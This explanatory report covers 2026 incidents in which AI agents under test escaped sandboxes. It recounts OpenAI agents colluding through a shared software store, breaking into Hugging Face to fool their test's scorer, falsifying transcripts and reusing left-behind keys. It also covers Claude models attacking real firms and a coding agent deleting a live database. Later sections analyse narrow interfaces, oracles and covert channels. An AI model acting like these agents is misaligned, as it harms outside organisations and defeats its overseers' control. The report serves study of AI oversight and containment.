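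Fixing them is slower, partly because a developer's repair protects only the customers who install it. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a faulty program, and each week half of those still exposed install the fix. An attacker who needs a week to prepare will find 500 of them exposed, but one who needs only a day will find about 906. If the organisations moved faster and halved the number exposed every day, the faster attacker would find only 500. Haigh therefore wants organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't update them. The success of ARTEX suggests that many organisations fall far short of this.

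The comparison with fuzzers is also incomplete, because after a fuzzer finds a fault, a person still has to work out how to exploit it, break in and move through the network. An AI agent can do all of this. Many break-ins also don't depend on faulty code. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, so finding software flaws would not have prevented them, though better login methods might have.

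Kapoor is probably right about well-maintained software, whose owners can search it thoroughly and distribute fixes automatically. He is less convincing about neglected systems, of which there are many. His argument also concerns tools that do what their users want. A fuzzer won't attack a supplier that its owner never mentioned, but AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than OpenAI's previous models did. A company that uses such an agent to find flaws has to give it access to the systems it is supposed to protect.

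## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

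About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but they could all install software from the same store inside OpenAI's network.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, which nobody had intended. No model has ever solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another. An agent that can't complete its task and rarely gives up has plenty of time to look for a way to cheat.

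### Two months of warnings

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet that it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access through the software store and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed part of this activity.

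On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the run need not stop. The agents carried on until their activity crashed the store late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered how far they had got, rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise that the agents' communication mattered.

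### The attack and the search for the attacker

Within about a day, agents had exploited another unknown flaw to get past the network restrictions and reach the internet. They also set up a new message board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

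The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face detected the attack, shut the intruders out and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model. It had found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safeguards on those models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests,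 so the investigators used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from their later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including login details for one of OpenAI's own security monitoring tools. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible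 when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the login details. OpenAI told the public the next day.

### What were the agents after?

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents took less than four hours to develop a universal cheat, which gave them the correct flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag another way.

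The agents broke into Hugging Face because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score their test. The scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly took part. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information. OpenAI thinks agents began contacting each other this way because it had trained them to work together through an official tool, where collaboration helped. That training may also explain the volunteering, since sacrificing its own task did not improve an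 agent's score.

About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified entries, apparently small trials of ways to deceive the scorer.

### The case that it was an ordinary failure

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the incident on the company's neglect of basic engineering. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that ordinary practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She also thinks that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and the company look less responsible. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, similarly blames "sloppiness". He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible breakaway hacking incident, and that some of its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

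The timeline gives them a lot of support. OpenAI's staff knew about a message board on 27 June and let the test continue. The company wanted its agents isolated but gave them a shared place to leave files. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write while they work, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The attackers' methods were also familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are old ones such as least privilege and short-lived passwords.

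Newport wrote before the August investigations, and part of his account has turned out to be wrong. He describes one system that produced an odd plan and carried it out, but hundreds of agents that OpenAI had started separately worked together on this attack for days. He also dismisses the idea of malicious intent in a language model as nonsensical. He may be right, but the intrusion into Hugging Face would have been the same whether or not the agents felt malice.

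The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. It compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Strangers at several universities improvised a defence, and the United States then founded an emergency response team. A wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build. On this view, the Hugging Face attack was a lesson that did fairly little damage, and society should use it to prepare for deliberate attacks by groups of agents, without banning risky experiments.

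This argument doesn't fit well with Khlaaf's, because the attack was not inevitable if basic engineering would have prevented it. The evidence favours Khlaaf in this case, since OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents, though a more careful company might still have a similar accident. The foundation's use of Perrow's theory is also awkward, because he wanted people to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that were prone to such accidents, which is roughly what opponents of superintelligence propose.

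The attack was clearly real, although a few critics suspected a publicity stunt. Hugging Face published its account before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI failed to notice for days that its models had hacked a partner, and law enforcement became involved. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers people who thought that OpenAI was simply advertising its models. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls OpenAI's announcement a masterclass in branding, but her complaint is that it made a serious matter sound like a friendly partnership.

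### The case that it was something new

OpenAI calls the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". It warns other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the limits of human attention and coordination will slow attackers down.

The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 found the main message board within hours. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and many agents passed parts of their work to others. They shared tools and agreed on signals for claiming a job or stopping another agent's. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. A human team could use the same methods but could not bring in hundreds of capable members that fast.

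The agents were not always effective. Some came into conflict over shared equipment, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much the collaboration helped overall, although some of the experiments needed more than one agent.

The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so it may have made them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details. The investigators had the messages and Hugging Face had its own records, so the scale of the attack is well established, but the account of the agents' motives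 is less certain.

Rao, in an essay written with AI assistance, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the agents' dramatic language. An agent that writes about sacrifice and the collective may be using those words as a convenient way to describe dividing up work. He also distinguishes between planning, organisation and goals. The agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal. Most of what they did was aimed at passing a test that people had set.

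Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is far more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. That group might then sabotage the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. It could gain control of the company's work as people delegated more of it to AI, and later take power over governments and armed forces that depended on the same systems.

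Cotra's percentage is an impression, and she doesn't present it as a measurement. Her scenario also requires agents to pursue a shared aim for months while hiding from people. In July, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from humans. Activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. But later agents could benefit from an earlier break-in even if none of the agents behind it were still running. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found security keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access.

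### Schneier's genie

Schneier's position, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, is somewhere between these two. He compares the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. OpenAI asked for success on a test, and its agents tried to get it by attacking another company. He thinks people can forbid this method next time but can never specify a goal completely enough to rule out every unwanted one. Alan Woodward, an academic who spoke to Scientific American, likewise denied that the agents were "running amok".

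This explains the attack better than rebellion does, but Schneier is wrong to say that the model did not understand the difference between solving the problem and stealing the solution. Wijk and colleagues later found that the instructions had specified which flaw to use and that agents knew the attack was not allowed. Clearer instructions may still help, but a lack of clarity wasn't the whole problem.

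Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, although the page offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is good evidence for Bengio and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can teach goals that developers did not intend. The Hugging Face attack also partly fills the gap that Uuk and colleagues found in the experimental evidence, since nobody designed the attack to test whether agents would misbehave.

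### How much did OpenAI's safeguards matter?

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models break into systems outside their task while taking ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its public coding product. The Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the rate of break-ins to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions. In the same experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each attack transcript it checked.

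Khlaaf and Newport can fairly cite this result. If a change of setup makes so much difference, the people who chose the July setup bear much of the responsibility. The result also suggests that the attack is a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave for ordinary customers.

But a hundredfold reduction is less comforting when there are many agents. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them in the July test. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, they might never have found each other, or one might have found a way into Hugging Face alone. Companies will also run far more agents than OpenAI did in that test. And the reduction was measured under better instructions, so the tendency could return when the instructions change. Rao describes a case from OpenAI's account in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm, but went ahead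 after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Anthropic's own cases

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in response to the news from OpenAI. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open, so the models didn't have to escape. They got into the organisations' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two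 organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
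- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

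Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. That view is reasonable for the research model, which false instructions had misled, and perhaps for Mythos 5, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it thought the real company was part of the exercise, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

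Anthropic is somewhat hopeful because the newest model behaved best, but it warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's newer models are less encouraging, since GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations.

Milder versions of the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack are not rare, although the attack's scale was unusual and OpenAI describes it as an outlier that depended on a rare combination of events. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports another case, from May,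 in which thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki that they only had permission to read.

### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained new powers over makers of general-purpose models on 2 August, under the EU's AI Act. In October it asked both companies for detailed information after finding their voluntary accounts inadequate.

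It is unclear whether the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some experts therefore think these incidents fall outside the Act, but a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

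On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

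## Can a narrow interface keep a capable agent harmless?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a software store that OpenAI had allowed them to use. An obvious lesson is that OpenAI should have allowed them less. Taken further, this becomes an argument that even a superintelligence would be safe if it had few enough ways to act:

1. A program can affect the outside world only through the calls (requests for a particular action) that other software accepts from it.
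2. People choose which calls that software accepts.
3. If no permitted call can do harm, alone or in combination with others, the program is harmless, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants.

Step 3 is true almost by definition, so a critic has to dispute the first two steps or deny that anyone can find a set of calls that is both harmless and useful.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, defend the first two steps for agents that buy and sell online. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worries that an agent might order a thousand pizzas, or call in a bomb threat to get its user out of a boring class. Desai and Riedl reply that one program can't read another's memory and can only send it a request in an agreed format, then receive a result or an error. An agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 a pint therefore needs the shop's software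 to process the order, and that software can require a login, a valid card and a delivery address.

A narrow interface is a good safeguard when an agent is ordering pizza. It is a weaker one against break-ins, because a target such as Hugging Face has not agreed to cooperate with the agent. It also helps less when an agent uses an ordinary web browser, since a shop's website may not be able to tell the agent from a customer. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to have acceptable values, although the argument above was supposed to make that unnecessary.

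### An assistant that can't send mail

Suppose a company gives Maria an AI assistant that can only read her calendar and propose meetings, which the calendar program shows her to accept or decline. If somebody hides an instruction in a calendar entry telling the assistant to email her appointments to a stranger, the assistant may be fooled, but it can't obey because its interface has no call for sending mail. Some consumer products already offer a similar choice. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), people who use Muse, the company's personal AI agent, can let it read their email without letting it send any.

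Maria's company is applying least privilege, which most software ignores. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Solitaire. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but on ordinary operating systems it runs with all of the user's access. It could search the user's email for secrets and sell them without breaking any of the system's rules.

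Mark Miller and other computer scientists have developed a stricter design called object capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing, such as a file, and gives permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a program that copies one file to another. If you give the program only the files' names, it needs permission to open all of your files, because you might have named any of them. If you open the two files yourself and pass them to the program, it needs access to nothing else.

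A program can get a capability only by starting with it, by creating the thing it refers to, or by receiving it from another program that already has it. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If Maria's assistant starts with a capability for the calendar, and no program it can reach will ever pass it a capability for the mail program, it can't reach the mail program by searching or guessing. This holds however intelligent the assistant is, provided the underlying system works as designed.

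Researchers are now adapting the idea to AI agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), the language model only proposes actions. A conventional program outside the model decides whether to authorise each one, and a separate gateway checks the authorisation before passing the request on. Such checks needn't make an agent much less useful. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks every call just before it runs. Across eight sets of security tests and three families of models, it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14, and the agents lost at most three points of usefulness. These tests involved outsiders trying to mislead the agent, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that is itself trying to get round the checks.

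Most agents have no such protection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an agent typically has access to all of its tools, whether or not its current task needs them. Unlike Solitaire's developer, the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance what it will be asked to do, and the user who assigns the task may know nothing about security. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) therefore proposes permissions that last only as long as the task. A language model drafts these permissions and a conventional program checks them, so the agent's limits depend partly on how well a model has understood the request.

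### How narrow is narrow?

One way to measure an interface is to count the possible messages that can pass through it. A system that can only answer yes or no twenty times has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible outputs. A reviewer working without breaks and spending one second on each could examine them all in about 12 days.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a 1,000-token reply (a page or two of text) has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. Each token carries up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information, and the whole reply up to about 16,600, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Most of those versions are gibberish, so the figures for readable text are lower, but nobody could inspect more than a tiny fraction of the possible replies in advance.

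This kind of limit works well against theft. At 20 bits a day, sending out one gigabyte of data would take about a million years. A large AI model takes up far more than a gigabyte, so a system behind such an interface could not send out a copy of itself.

But a cap on the number of bits limits only what a system can say, and the harm depends on what its output leads to. A 16,600-bit poem has no effect if nobody reads it, while an extremely narrow interface can be dangerous if it is connected to something important. For example, if a bank lets an agent approve or reject a $10 million transfer, one bit is enough to move the money.

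### Machines that only answer questions

The best-known proposal for a narrow interface is an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways to control one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this restricted design is considerably challenging to control. An oracle with the goal of escaping could choose answers that lead people to release it.

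*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually get it released. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, so it can't give the answer that would free it unless that answer is on the list. For example, people might give it a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best next week.

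A length limit that makes one answer safe may not make two answers safe. Suppose people are confident that none of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They have checked the 32 messages only individually, so they don't know whether any of the 1,024 possible pairs is dangerous. If nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

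Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to verify and reward each answer before asking for the next, and to build oracles whose only goal is the reward for their current answer. But the second part is a requirement about the oracle's goals, and the narrow interface was attractive because it was supposed to work whatever those goals were. It seems that it no longer does once people ask a series of questions. Cooperation between separate systems is also plausible, since in July some of OpenAI's agents gave up their chances on their own tasks to help other agents.

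An oracle can also cause what it predicts. If it names a company whose shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to make predictions come true this way. Most of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with no reward. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automated system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. Because the oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

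They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. With training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for that company, which would have come true only because the prediction was published.

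The counterfactual oracle's error is useful for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that stop coming true once people read them. The design still depends on an automated scorer that the oracle can't tamper with, and on an oracle whose only goal is its score.

### Flaws in the interface's own software

Step 2 of the argument assumes that software accepts only the calls its owners meant it to accept, but software with a security flaw can accept others. Maria's assistant has two permitted calls, but those calls go to a calendar program, which runs on an operating system and communicates over a network. If any of these mishandles an unusual request, the assistant may be able to do things it was not permitted to do.

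Miller and Shapiro note that the number of bugs tends to grow with the amount of code. This favours narrow interfaces, because software that accepts two kinds of request can be much smaller than software that accepts two thousand. Engineers can verify a small enough piece of software, as they did with the seL4 kernel. But everything the interface relies on must also be secure, and many such systems rely on Linux, in which OpenAI's agents have found hundreds of serious flaws.

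Miller and Shapiro's reasoning also leaves out covert channels, which are unintended ways of sending information, such as the timing channels that seL4's secrecy proof excludes. Suppose a system may only answer yes or no but can choose when to answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 delays, each answer can carry 11 bits instead of one. Designers who anticipate this channel can close it by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

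Commercial pressure makes thorough checking less likely. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report that Meta delayed Muse's launch after employees testing it found security flaws and safeguards that could sometimes be bypassed. Meta later decided that Muse had reached the minimum level of safety for release. The delay suggests that Meta took the problems seriously, but also that an interface can seem secure in design and still have flaws when people first use it.

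### People who act on the output

A person who trusts an agent can do things for it that its interface prevents it from doing itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one player pretends to be an imprisoned oracle and tries to persuade another, the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle players won surprisingly often. This is weak evidence, because the games were not controlled experiments and nothing real depended on the outcome. However, the oracle players were human, and a superintelligent agent could be more persuasive.

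In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith gave two reasons not to worry about persuasion by language models. First, he argued that people already have to cope with cults, despots and internet trolls. If the systems that guard dangerous weapons can't withstand bad advice, some human fanatic will eventually defeat them, so the remedy is to strengthen those systems. Second, he expected that a manipulative AI would start by talking people into smaller foolish acts, which would put everyone on their guard.

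The first reason is sound but limited, and strengthening those systems protects against both people and machines. The second depends on people being able to recognise bad advice. If an agent had given a thousand excellent answers, people would trust it greatly, and the person acting on the next answer might have no way of knowing that it was bad.

Companies try to deal with this by having the agent ask for approval. Before Muse sends an email or buys something, it shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits. This is a good safeguard only when the user can judge the action. Maria can judge whether she wants a meeting on Tuesday, but a programmer who has to approve 10,000 lines of new code in one morning will probably rely on the agent's summary of them.

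### Harmless calls that combine

Miller and Shapiro distinguish between permission, which is what a program may do directly, and authority, which is everything it can cause, including through other programs. Maria's assistant has no permission to send mail, but when she accepts a meeting it proposes, the calendar program emails an invitation to the other guests. If the assistant chooses the title and the guest list, it therefore has the authority to send any sentence to anyone, as long as Maria clicks "accept" without looking closely.

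The company could restrict titles to a fixed list and guests to Maria's colleagues. The assistant could still send guests about 5 bits of information with each invitation by choosing among the 40 one-hour slots in a working week. That hardly matters for an office assistant, but it shows how difficult it is to remove all authority from a useful program.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* describes a classic case called the confused deputy. A compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write in a protected part of a mainframe because it kept statistics there. It also let users choose where to put their debugging output. One user realised he could choose the billing file, which was in the same protected area, and the compiler overwrote it. Both of the compiler's permissions were reasonable, but together they let him destroy a file he had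 no right to touch. Object capabilities would have prevented this, because he would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

Checking every combination of permitted calls soon becomes impossible, because an agent with 20 of them can make about 10 trillion different sequences of ten. Designers therefore look for general rules about which abilities are dangerous together. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* warns against giving one agent access to private data, access to outside content and the ability to act, because a stranger's text could then direct the agent to misuse the data. Sophos sells security software, but it acknowledges that the best-known examples are still demonstrations by researchers. It adds that the agents customers want have all three abilities.

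### Owners who widen access because it pays

Smith's essay also made a simple version of the narrow-interface argument. Language models only talk, he wrote, and only when somebody prompts them. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario in which AI systems steal millions from banks and pay a laboratory to make a deadly microbe. Smith pointed out that a language model could not connect to a bank unless people built it to do so.

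Smith changed his mind in 2026, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, which Asia Times reprinted. He had overlooked that computer code is a language too. A system that can only produce text can write programs, and it can act once somebody adds software that runs them. An oracle can also act if a short program repeatedly queries it for the next call to make, makes the call and returns the result. Smith still thinks a robot uprising is a long way off, because AI systems will need people for physical work for years. But he now expects economic pressure to remove people from any process that they slow down.

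His claim about banks was correct, including the exception. The interface held, and then people chose to build a wider one. In December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots, its personal agents, could pay for purchases through a digital wallet developed with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents by February 2026. Some tools let an agent read data, some help it reason, and others let it change something, for example by editing a file or transferring money. Tools that let an agent change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools released by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

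Stein also separated narrow tools, such as access to a single service through its API, from general ones, such as control of a whole web browser. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads included some way to take action. So the actions that matter most seem to happen where agents are least restricted, whereas Desai and Riedl's argument is strongest for agents that use well-defined APIs.

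These figures count downloads, mostly by software developers, and a downloaded tool may never run. Stein could match download figures to only about a fifth of the tool packages. A language model classified the tools, and human judges agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, but only 72% on whether it is narrow or general. The growth in tools for taking action is too large for these problems to explain, but the shift to general tools is less certain.

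Consumer products are moving the same way. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026), Dots can use more than 10,000 add-ons, connect to email and calendars, and draw on health and financial data that users share. They can also log in to websites with saved passwords, and OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse can write software and connect itself to any service with a public API. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, told Engadget that users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more".

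Both companies require users to approve every purchase, and neither agent sees the user's actual card details. But approving actions takes effort, and the companies are reducing the need for it where they can. OpenAI describes Dots as less likely than before to ask for permission that the user has already given. Users can let Muse do things other than buying without asking each time, and by default it asks about only some actions. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* suggests changing this to "always ask", at least until the interruptions become too annoying. The article also notes that Muse works without a connection to other services, but can then do somewhat less.

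Companies are also under pressure to give agents more access. Sophos says that trial projects fail when their agents are too restricted to be useful. *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (Ugochukwu, 2026) describes the opposite mistake at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. An AI coding agent found an access token with far broader powers than its job required, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. A token restricted to the job would have prevented this. The agent needed neither superintelligence nor hostile goals to do this damage, which is reason enough to apply least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its job requires.

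### When the argument holds

A narrow interface would keep even a superintelligence harmless if all of the following were true:

- The permitted calls are safe in every sequence, and after counting everything that other programs and people will do in response.
- The software and hardware that enforce the limits have no flaws the system can exploit, and the system can't alter them.
- Anyone who acts on the output can verify it without trusting the system, or else the worst permitted output would do little damage.
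- Nobody later widens the system's access or connects its output to something more powerful.

Some narrow interfaces come close to keeping a capable agent harmless while still making it useful. Suppose mathematicians choose a theorem and ask a superintelligence to prove it. A small, well-tested program checks the proof and reports only whether it is valid, and nobody reads the proof. The system can't persuade anyone of anything, and it can't pass off a false theorem as true unless the checker is faulty. The most it can do is withhold a proof. The mathematicians can learn that the theorem is true without knowing the system's goals.

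Few jobs produce output that can be checked entirely mechanically, as a proof can. The programmer can test the code that the online shop's repair agent produces but can't fully verify it, and a personal assistant is useful largely because it writes to strangers and spends money. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI is partly an attempt to get more useful work out of a system that doesn't act.

The last condition is the hardest to guarantee, because it depends on what people will want in the future. It also has to hold for every owner of such a system. A laboratory that kept its superintelligence behind a proof checker would not restrain a competitor that had given a similar system a web browser and a bank account.

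## What separates an AI agent from a human attacker besides skill?

An AI agent with a web browser and a bank account has roughly the same access as a human intruder with a stolen laptop. Critics of the superintelligence argument could fairly ask why anyone should fear the agent more if it were also about as skilled as a good human hacker. One answer is that software differs from people in ways that have little to do with skill. It can copy itself and work without sleep, no court can imprison it, and a thousand copies of one model may all pursue the same goal.

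### Copying

An AI agent that could copy itself would have an ability that no human hacker has. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they can use only the methods their makers gave them, whereas the agent could look for another way in, as a human can. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, regard self-directed replication as the decisive difference between a rogue cyber agent and a rogue armed robot. The robot will run out of fuel and ammunition, and soldiers have to destroy it only once, but defenders would have to find every copy of an agent that had spread across many networks.

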